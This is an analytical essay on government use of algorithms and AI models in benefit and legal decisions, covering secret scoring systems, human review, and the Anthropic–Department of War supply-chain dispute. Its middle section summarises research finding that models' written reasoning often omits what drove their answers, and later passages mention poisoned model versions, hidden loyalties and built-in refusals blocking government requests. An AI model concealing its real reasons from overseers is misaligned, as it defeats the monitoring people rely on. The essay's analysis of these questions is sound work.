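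The warnings were a weak remedy because a judge who reads that a score may be unreliable, but cannot find out how unreliable, has no sensible way to adjust for it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's own "lack of understanding of COMPAS" was a significant problem in the case.

Houston's teachers did better in court a year later. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (United States District Court, Southern District of Texas, 2017) concerned scores that compared the growth in pupils' test results with the state average. SAS, which also supplied software for MiDAS, calculated the scores and kept the method secret even from the school district. The district did not audit the scores, yet it set a goal of removing at least 85% of the teachers whose scores marked them as ineffective. The teachers' expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could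 but still could not reproduce the scores.

The district had also told teachers that it could not correct one score without paying SAS to rerun the analysis for everybody, which might change other teachers' scores. A teacher who wanted to check her own score would therefore need the data behind everyone else's. The judge compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers whose employer had dismissed them over drug tests after the samples were destroyed, leaving them nothing to retest.

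The district argued that due process did not entitle teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. The judge agreed and said the proper remedy was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". He let the due process claim continue but dismissed the claim that the scores were irrational, because the constitution allows governments to use blunt tools. The case then settled. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement had in practice ended dismissals based on the scores, because the district had no contractor "willing or able" to meet the court's standards.

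The Hague District Court reached a similar result in 2020 with SyRI, a Dutch system that linked government records to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The state refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could then change their behaviour to avoid detection. The court did not order the state to publish them. But it held that the legislation violated the right to private life and could have no binding effect, because neither the people concerned nor the judges could verify how SyRI worked, and the law did not require the state to tell people it had flagged them.

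The approach in Houston and The Hague seems better than the one in *Loomis*. Under it, a supplier can keep its method secret, but the government then needs other evidence before it dismisses a teacher. However, the government may lose a tool that works. Nobody showed that SyRI's indicators were bad, only that outsiders could not check them.

### The case for secrecy

Gaming is a serious concern when a system chooses whom to investigate. If the Housing Support Agency announces that it investigates tenants whose rent exceeds 60% of their declared income, a dishonest tenant can declare slightly more income to stay under the threshold. Gaming is a much weaker reason for secrecy in a program like BOSCO, which decides who is entitled to something. The entitlement rules are already public, and a person who arranges her affairs to meet them is usually just obeying the law.

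Some indicators are also hard to fake, such as a death certificate or an employer's tax return. Where indicators are easier to fake, the agency can reduce gaming by choosing some households at random. Suppose it picks 400 of its 4,000 investigations a year this way. If 35% of flagged households and 10% of all households owe money, it finds about 100 fewer overpayments. But no tenant can be sure of avoiding an investigation, and the agency learns how many overpayments its score misses. It could also publish each year's indicators after replacing them.

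Trade secrets matter because a supplier that has to publish its method may lose its advantage over competitors. It might then charge governments more or stop selling to them. That risk is a good reason for an agency to settle the terms of access before signing a contract, while it can still choose another supplier. It does little to justify keeping a teacher, who did not sign the contract, from seeing how a decision about her was made.

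Privacy is sometimes the hardest objection to answer. Checking one Houston teacher's score required other pupils' test results. In CK's case, an expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK would need other people's scores from the six months before and after hers to verify what the company had told her. Those people had not agreed to have their data used this way. Removing names helps, but a person who knows someone's age, address and income may still recognise them.

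A court can inspect the material, appoint a sworn expert to do so, or let the claimant's lawyers see it under a confidentiality order, all without making it public. Spain's court suggested several conditions that could protect BOSCO, such as a signed promise to use the code only for checking the program. These arrangements resolve most objections based on trade secrets and privacy, and many based on security.

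Closed inspection, in which only the judge sees the evidence, can be unfair to a claimant who cannot respond to it. In trade secret lawsuits, EU rules let at least one person from each side, along with the lawyers, see the protected material. Courts could apply the same rule in benefits disputes.

The cost is harder to avoid. Omar can't pay an expert $20,000 to recover an allowance of $500 a month. The expense makes more sense if the expert may publish her conclusions, but not the code, because thousands of other tenants can then rely on them. An auditor with a standing right of access could also examine the code before anyone had to sue.

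### Why weights and stated reasons are not explanations

Someone who obtains the code of a fixed-rule program can find the line that stopped Omar's allowance, but a language model has no such line. Its developer may publish the weights, which are the numbers that training produces, and a model can have 100 billion of them. Reading one a second would take more than 3,000 years, and the reader still would not know why the model refused a claim.

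Published weights are still useful for testing. An outsider can rerun a case with one fact changed, provided the agency kept the exact version of the model, its instructions and every document the model received. Suppose the model recommends refusing Omar's claim in 70 runs out of 100, but in only 20 when the tester replaces his foreign surname with a local one. The surname clearly affects the recommendation. The test can't show that the surname caused Omar's actual refusal, since the model sometimes recommends refusal under the local name too. A court would probably not need proof of that to conclude that the agency should stop using the system.

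Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that text may omit what actually produced the answer. An agency that saves the text or turns it into a letter may therefore give an incomplete explanation of the decision.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. Working at the AI company Anthropic, they gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note in the file that gave away an answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. In the other cases, an official reading the reasoning would have found an argument for the answer but no sign of the hint that had prompted it.

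A second Anthropic study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out the last digit. The model got the right answer, but when asked how, it described carrying the one, the standard school method, which it had not used.

These results come from older models and artificial tasks, so we cannot use the percentages to estimate how often a benefits agency's current model would leave out a cause. Even so, OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) found that a monitor reading a model's written reasoning usually detected misbehaviour better than one that saw only the model's actions and answers. An investigator should therefore want the written reasoning, but treat it as a witness's statement that other evidence may contradict.

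How much this matters depends on the decision. If tenants without a valid lease are legally entitled to nothing, and Omar has no valid lease, the refusal is correct whatever happened inside the model, and officials can check the stated reason against the file. But if the model has to judge whether evidence is "weak", it might accept patchy payslips from one tenant and refuse them from another because of a surname, giving a plausible reason each time. Officials are unlikely to detect that without comparing many similar cases.

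### The argument for a scrutable state

EFF's *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026) says that systems governments use to support consequential decisions must be "interpretable, explainable and auditable", and that many of the most popular AI designs are not. If governments applied this standard strictly, they could not use most language models for benefit claims.

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, is much more hopeful. He calls a government "scrutable" if outsiders can understand the grounds for its decisions and see who is responsible for them. His argument starts from the old problem that governments need experts to deal with complicated technology, but courts, legislators and the public then struggle to follow what those experts do. Justice John Paul Stevens is supposed to have said of a technical case about air pollution, "When I get so confused, I go with the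 agency."

American law responded by making agencies keep records, give reasons and follow procedures. According to Caputo, these requirements piled up until they made government slower and harder to understand. The US took three years to change one number, its limit for fine particles in the air. The agency had to process 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble. Reading the comments at a minute each would take one person about six years of full-time work.

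AI could make that reading easier. Caputo thinks that courts and legislators could use it to translate technical material and find the assumptions behind a decision, instead of just checking that a paper trail exists. Agencies would have to keep a dossier on each AI system covering its purpose, testing, monitoring and versions. Judges would give more weight to the decisions of agencies that had audited their systems to a set standard. He thinks current technology could support this basic arrangement, but he calls full verification of an agency's reasoning more speculative because it depends on advances in understanding and overseeing models.

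The argument assumes that human officials are hard to scrutinise too, and there is good evidence for this. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly preferred the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as the reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had mattered. An official who refuses a claim because she is tired may be just as sincere and mistaken about her reasons. A tester with a saved copy of a model can spend an afternoon showing it the same file 100 times with different surnames, and it will have no memory of the earlier trials. Nobody can test an official this way, so in this respect a model can be easier to scrutinise than a person.

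Caputo's hope that overseers could read more with less effort also depends on their tools being reliable. A model that overlooks 1% of the 700,000 comments it summarises would miss 7,000, possibly including the only ones from people with a rare illness. A court that uses the same model as the agency may miss the same comments. It could use a different model and have a person read a random sample, though this would save less work.

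If reading takes less effort, people may also write more. An agency that can produce a 2,000-page justification as easily as a 200-page one might make a weak assumption harder to find, and its opponents could send millions of generated comments. Caputo expects the overall burden to fall because an agency can reuse one good evaluation of a system across many decisions. This seems plausible for a stable program that handles the same kind of claim every day, but less so if the supplier changes the model every few months.

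The most doubtful assumption is that the overseer will get the records at all. Spanish judges ordered the release of BOSCO's code in September 2025, and Civio was still waiting for it at the end of the year. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Civio was preparing to cite the judgment in new requests to other public bodies, including requests about algorithms in social security and the employment service. An AI model could probably check a program like BOSCO against the regulations quickly, but Civio first spent seven years in dispute with the government to win the right to see the code.

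## When a human official counts as the decision-maker

An agency that cannot or will not explain its software can instead offer the assurance that an official reads the output and signs the decision. Many legal safeguards apply only when no human took a real part in the decision, so the signature can affect whether they apply. The official's review can protect a claimant if the official is willing to disagree with the system. Otherwise, the claimant may lose those safeguards while the result stays the same.

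### What a reviewer can add

Suppose a benefits agency runs 100,000 claims through a fraud detector, and 1,000 of them (1%) are fraudulent. The detector flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. That makes 900 correct flags and 4,950 wrong ones, so only about 15% of the flagged claims are fraudulent. The share is this low because there are 99 honest claims for every fraudulent one. An official who hears that the detector catches 90% of fraud could easily think a flagged claim is 90% likely to be fraudulent.

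Suppose officials review every flag. They might uphold nine in ten regardless of merit, or investigate each claim independently. Assume that officials who investigate independently recognise 90% of fraudulent claims and 98% of honest ones.

| Review | Frauds upheld | Honest claimants penalised | Upheld flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| Nine flags in ten upheld regardless of merit | 810 | 4,455 | 15% |
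| Independent investigation | 810 | 99 | 89% |

Careful and careless reviewers each catch 810 frauds, and neither group finds the 100 that the detector missed. But the careless reviewers penalise 45 times as many honest people. They overturn 585 flags, which the agency could present as proof that humans are in control. The careful reviewers overturn 4,941, or 84%, and a manager who trusts the detector might think these reviewers are bad at their jobs. At two hours per flag, careful review takes 11,700 hours, or roughly the work of seven full-time staff.

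### When a score is already a decision

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, people have a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent, and for decisions authorised by a law that contains suitable safeguards. The last exception matters most for governments because they can write such laws.

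The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by having a person sign off on the decision. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made that harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender negative information about a woman called OQ, and the lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA told her the score but kept the weights behind it secret, and said its customers made the actual decisions.

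The court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA would not have had to explain OQ's score, because it would have decided nothing, and the lender could not have explained a score it had not calculated. A government agency and its supplier could shift responsibility to each other in the same way.

As a comment on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the ruling depended on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. A claimant could argue that an agency upholding nine in ten fraud flags is doing much the same. But the rate of agreement is a poor test of whether reviewers exercise judgment. If 99% of flags were correct, careful reviewers would uphold nearly all of them too. Careless reviewers could also appear more independent by cancelling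 a few more flags at random.

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to a breach of Article 22 of the GDPR. Public bodies may face less financial risk, because the GDPR lets each country decide whether to fine them.

### The British and European tests of human involvement

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 with a more permissive one on 5 February 2026. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When such a decision is significant, the new Article 22C requires safeguards that let people learn about it, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), calls the change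 a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*.

None of the Article 22C safeguards applies once a human is meaningfully involved, even if the AI strongly influenced the result. Whether they apply therefore depends largely on how "meaningful" is interpreted, and the agency is usually the first to interpret it, much as American agencies decide which of their own systems are high-impact.

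Under the ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer is meaningfully involved only if they understand the system's limits, consider the relevant facts and have authority to change the result, all before the decision takes effect. Spot checks are not enough because they leave some people's cases unchecked. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as meaningful involvement either. Under these criteria, the officials who uphold nine flags in ten regardless of merit are not meaningfully involved, even if they sign off on every case.

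A less protective part of the draft says a system may not be making a decision if it only applies a simple rule that a human has already set, such as which payment cards a business accepts. If courts applied this reasoning to benefits, a program that stops payments above a fixed income limit might fall outside the safeguards, even though it could be as wrong about someone's income as any learned model. In November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. A draft impact assessment from the ICO (2026) mentions evidence that organisations are applying the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently.

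The Act lets the Secretary of State change the test through regulations specifying that certain cases do, or do not, have meaningful human involvement. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but a government that uses these systems can still propose that its own procedures count.

The intelligence services face a much weaker test. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". Under that wording, a decision seems to escape the label if an official could have rejected it, even if no official ever rejects one.

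The EU's AI Act covers assisted decisions as well as automated ones. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many that assess eligibility for public benefits. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The operator must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

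Walter (2023) complained that the Act, then a draft, gave no consideration to human error in supervising AI. This was too harsh, since the draft already required developers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. But Walter's underlying objection still applies, because reviewers who are aware of a bias may still be unable to resist it. He would use human supervisors only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the specific case.

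### Whether a decision needs a human conclusion

In late 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest that he had asked it to cancel. An officer, Ian Celantano, typed some details into a template, and a computer produced a letter that Celantano never read. It said the tax office would accept a "payout figure" of A$839,115.43, including interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later told him that the letter had been a mistake and that he still owed about A$361,000.

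In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three Federal Court of Australia judges agreed with Pintarich about what the letter naturally meant, but he lost by two votes to one. The majority held that a decision to cancel the interest required both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of it, and Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. Australia's highest court refused to hear a further appeal because it was too unlikely to succeed, according to The Tax Institute (2018).

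Justice Kerr disagreed. He compared Celantano to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with an error and signs it without checking. Such an official, he reasoned, has still made a decision. For Kerr, the test was whether the letter came from the agency's normal practices and would look like a decision to an outsider. He also thought the law had to accept that machines now make some decisions without any human thought. The majority thought such cases were unlikely to arise often, but Kerr doubted that.

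His view seems better as a rule for agencies that use software. The majority's approach lets an agency disown a letter because of what its employee was thinking, which the recipient cannot know. The mistake favoured the taxpayer in this case, but the majority's reasoning could also help someone whose claim was refused automatically. She could argue that the agency had never decided her claim, though winning that argument would not itself get her the money.

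Legislatures can settle by statute who counts as the decision-maker. Kerr mentioned an Australian law on business names that treats a computer's decisions as the agency's own. Where no such law exists, the question remains open. In *Struggling to combat the code*, Sinclair (2025) asks whether administrative decisions need human cognition at all, and how far courts should defer to a model's predictions.

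### The duty to ask whether the system works

English law also allows people to challenge a decision that an official signed without making reasonable inquiries. In a 1976 case, the newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, wanted to keep its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability. Teachers were threatening not to help with selection, and the education minister doubted that the council could choose the pupils before term began. He ordered it to go ahead with an earlier plan to abolish selection, without finding out whether it could manage without the teachers. The House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it.

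In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) argues that this *Tameside* duty covers AI-assisted decisions. If a system materially influences the result, the authority should inquire into both the facts of the case and whether the system is suitable and reliable. How much it must find out depends on the statute and on how heavily it relies on the output.

Courts enforce the duty sparingly. In a 2014 dispute over where to rebury King Richard III, the High Court held that public authorities decide for themselves what to investigate, and that a judge should intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. A judge should not intervene just because another inquiry would have been sensible. The Court of Appeal added in 2019 that the wider an official's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information.

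Paul Craig, a scholar of administrative law, doubts that this deferential standard is enough for AI. He wants the duty to be more demanding when AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer review where it threatens fundamental rights. Huq replies that the existing test is sufficient, because once officials depend heavily on a system, its reliability becomes central to whether their decision is rational.

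Huq is probably right about an agency that never checked how accurate its system was. If officials penalise people because of a fraud flag without finding out that 85% of flags are wrong, a court could fairly say that no reasonable agency would have been satisfied with what it knew. The deferential test is less useful when an agency has checked badly. The Housing Support Agency tested its risk score but counted every repayment as proof of debt. Under the Richard III ruling, it could reply that it had made an inquiry and that a better one was merely desirable. A judge applying Craig's closer review would be more likely to examine how the agency had counted, so Craig's proposal would do more about agencies that vouch for their own systems.

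Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) examines two tools that help caseworkers at the British Home Office, one of which summarises asylum interviews. It finds that the government has not adequately assessed how the tools affect the quality of decisions or whether they discriminate. The Home Office's own 2025 evaluation found that the summary tool saved about 23 minutes per case, but that 9% of the summaries in its trial were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview transcript. The time saved is valuable when people wait months for an answer, but caseworkers will lose much of it if they check every summary against the full transcript. If they don't check, they may base a decision on something the applicant never said.

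### How people respond to machine advice

Classic experiments found that people have a strong tendency to trust automated aids. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had 80 students do a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event that the other instruments showed, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended something the instruments contradicted, its users followed it about 65% of the time.

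Doctors are less easily misled, though not immune. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), in *Automation Bias*, pooled several studies of software that advises clinicians and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. For example, if doctors would misjudge 20 of 100 cases without the software, wrong advice would raise that to about 25.

Evidence from public decisions is more mixed. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group being civil servants. Participants made decisions about teachers' contracts after seeing a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. In all three experiments, they followed the algorithm no more than the expert. This is evidence against a special trust in machines, but people could still defer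 too much to both algorithms and experts.

In the second experiment, participants instead deferred selectively. They were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether the advice came from a person or an algorithm. The civil servants, who were tested shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, did not show this pattern. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination.

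Selective deference could produce unfair outcomes even when the detector is fair. Suppose the 4,950 wrongly flagged claimants are split equally between two ethnic groups. If reviewers clear 80% of one group and 40% of the other, they penalise 495 people in the first and 1,485 in the second. The reviewers caused the whole difference, since the detector wrongly flagged the same number of people in each group.

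Some of the better evidence for human review comes from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault made the software show staff some incorrect risk scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff handling real calls were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. These staff could compare the score with the caller's account and other records, which an official who sees only a red flag cannot do.

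*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of nearly 1,900 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which judges saw the defendant's risk score in some cases and not in others. Seeing the score did not make their bail decisions more accurate. But following the algorithm alone would have made the decisions worse, so the judges were contributing useful judgment of their own.

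Advice can also change what people are trying to achieve. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) reports an experiment in which 2,140 members of the public made simulated decisions about bail and government loans. The risk scores improved participants' predictions but also made them more cautious about lending, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. An agency that checked only the accuracy of the predictions would have missed this.

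### Green's critique and the replies

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies and argued that people often can't do the oversight these policies expect. Green also argued that requiring oversight makes faulty algorithms look acceptable and lets agencies and suppliers blame the official at the end of the process for problems they built into it. Green proposed that agencies provide evidence that an algorithm is appropriate for the task and that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review that justification before the agency used the algorithm.

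The first objection is a little too sweeping, because staff in the Allegheny study did catch errors, and Green's general conclusion doesn't change that. But the study also supports his demand for evidence, because nobody could have known in advance that the hotline staff would do better than the students in the flight simulator. Workload may explain part of the difference. In comments quoted by the Ford School (2025), where he teaches, Green points out that overseers often have many cases and little time.

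Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights said in September 2026 that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. It wants reviewers who are informed and independent enough to reach a view that is not simply shaped by the system. In *Human rights in the loop*, Crick (2026), who advises a British government department but wrote in a personal capacity, says reviewers also need permission, practical power and time to act on that view. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, argues for designing institutions on the assumption that overseers may fail, for instance by having them decide in groups and serve limited terms.

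AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-giving without reasoners* (2025) cites the law professor Adam Samaha, who argues that rubber-stamping can sometimes produce good decisions at a tolerable cost, especially when officials are overworked. Rubber-stamping is reasonable when the recommendations are very accurate or mistakes are easy to reverse. If 99% of flags were correct and a wrong one only delayed a payment by a day, two hours of investigation per flag would be hard to justify. But the agency is then relying on the system's accuracy, and should say so instead of presenting the signature as a safeguard.

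An agency can test which kind of reviewer it has. Airports test baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. A benefits agency could similarly mix 200 flagged claims that investigators have already found to be honest into its reviewers' ordinary work. Reviewers who uphold nine flags in ten regardless of merit would penalise about 180 of those claimants, while careful reviewers would penalise about four. The agency would have to block these penalties before they reached anyone, and someone outside the review team should choose the cases. At two hours a case, the test would take 400 hours of careful review, and it would give a court much better evidence than a reviewer's signature.

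## Control divided between a government and its model supplier

An agency can retrain or replace a reviewer who upholds every flag. It has less control over a language model it buys, because the supplier decides how to train the model and may also decide when to change it. Suppose the Housing Support Agency's supplier does not want its model used to search tenants' letters for signs of fraud. The supplier could train the model to refuse, which would make it hard for the agency to do the search at all. If the supplier instead prohibited the search only in the contract, the model would still do it, and the agency could go ahead and risk a lawsuit.

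The difference between technical and contractual power became important in 2026, when Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, refused to let the US Department of War use them for every lawful purpose. (The Trump administration has used that name for the Defense Department since September 2025.)

### What a supplier keeps after the sale

Suppliers make many of the important choices before they deliver a model. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, notes in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic has blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Anthropic also trains Claude to follow a written "constitution" of general principles, including respect for privacy and political freedom.

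The supplier's power over a model after delivery depends mainly on where the model runs. If an agency sends its requests to the supplier's computers, the supplier may be able to read them, block some of them, replace the model or withdraw the service. It may be unable to do any of this if the model runs on systems that the government controls. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, describes Anthropic's powers over Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security agencies.

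| What a supplier may keep | Kind of power | Claude Gov on the department's systems |
|---|---|---|
| Training choices and built-in refusals | Technical | Anthropic makes these choices before delivery |
| Updates | Technical | Anthropic must train a whole new model, which the department tests and approves before using it |
| Monitoring | Technical | A tool gives requests risk scores, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot block anything |
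| Power to switch off | Technical | Anthropic has none once the model is in use |
| Usage terms | Contractual | Anthropic forbids certain uses but cannot enforce this through the software |

A supplier can restrict how a government uses a model through contract terms and through training, and the two can overlap. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance was only a contract term, but a model trained to respect privacy might still refuse some surveillance tasks. The department would have to test the model to find out.

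A supplier also gains power when its customer depends on it. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Claude was until recently the only large language model publicly known to operate on the Pentagon's classified systems. Staff have to remove it from each connected program separately, and any replacement must pass strict security reviews. Approving a second supplier would remove much of this power, even if Anthropic's contract and software stayed the same.

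### The dispute over "any lawful use"

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The terms for the defence department's work always prohibited two uses: mass surveillance of Americans, and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could pick a target, decide that the conditions for attacking it were met and fire. With those terms in place, the department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

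In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to include "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. Under such a clause, the supplier adds no limits beyond those in the law.

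Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two restrictions. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, he argued that existing law "was not written to address" what AI makes possible. Suppose an agency may lawfully buy location records for 10 million people. At ten minutes for each person's records, reading them all would take more than 800 staff a full year, so in practice the agency would look at only a few people. A model could read them all quickly, without any change in the law that allowed the purchase.

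Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise, he said, the department would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February.

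The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the department and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation on social media and said that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, finished a four-page memorandum justifying the designation on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the official letter, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

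### Two statutes and two results

Anthropic sued on 9 March in the Northern District of California and the D.C. Circuit because the department had used two statutes, and challenges under one of them, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the D.C. Circuit. That act covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The other statute, section 3252 of the federal code on the armed forces, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system.

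Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 Act. The appeals court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

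On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism. Michael wrote in the memorandum that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by acting without first giving it notice or a chance to respond.

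Notice could have made a difference in this case. Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Given notice, Anthropic could have explained that it had no access to the model once the department was using it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. The government later argued instead that a future version might arrive already "poisoned". Lin replied that the department tests each new model and decides when to deploy it.

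Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252, which she read as aimed at covert sabotage rather than open insistence on contract terms. The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority to bar military contractors from all business with Anthropic. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so trust was the only factor specific to Anthropic.

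Lin rejected Anthropic's separation-of-powers claim that neither Congress nor the Constitution gave the President authority to order every agency to stop using its products. She noted that the company had mentioned procurement statutes and Congress's control of spending only in passing. Under Supreme Court precedent, a claim that a president exceeded a statute is not automatically a constitutional claim. She therefore held that Anthropic had not proved its claim, but she did not decide that a president may ban any supplier from the whole government. Anthropic's narrower arguments did better, as in Arkansas, where the home-care patients won because of a defective notice.

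On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the 2018 Act by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department "had ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk. He found no due process violation because the department had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given it a fair chance to contest them. He rejected the First Amendment claim because, in his view, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

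Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had said she did not see "any evidence of maliciousness", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

The rulings differ partly because of the wording of the statutes, since "any person" is broader than "an adversary". But the judges also saw the facts differently. Katsas stressed that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin discussed a 2025 incident in which the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, and Anthropic then worked with the agency to solve the problem. Both judges can be right, because the two disputed restrictions were only contract terms while other restrictions were built into the model.

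Katsas also relied on a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation overseas. He said the dispute left the department unsure that Claude would perform as needed. Lin gave it little weight. The evidence for the dispute was a comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive to another supplier, and Amodei had told the department he did not object to the use. Doubt about the contract would not have stopped the software, since Anthropic could not enforce the contract remotely. But a commander might still hesitate to plan an operation around a tool if lawyers could later decide that the contract forbade its use.

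Lin's order is more convincing about interference with a model already in use, because the government abandoned its argument on that point. The department has a better case about future versions, because a test can miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions. This is also why people worry about hidden loyalties in models. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing. That description fits every large language model, so it cannot explain why the department excluded Claude.

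The government's strongest reply is that it had a specific reason to distrust Anthropic, and that ending the company's own contracts would not have stopped Claude from reaching the department through other contractors' products. Lin answered that Michael's memorandum never mentioned this problem and that ordinary procurement rules appear to deal with it. Nobody disputed that the department could choose another supplier.

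CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) says that the appeals ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, had supported Anthropic in the case. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own words describe different threats.

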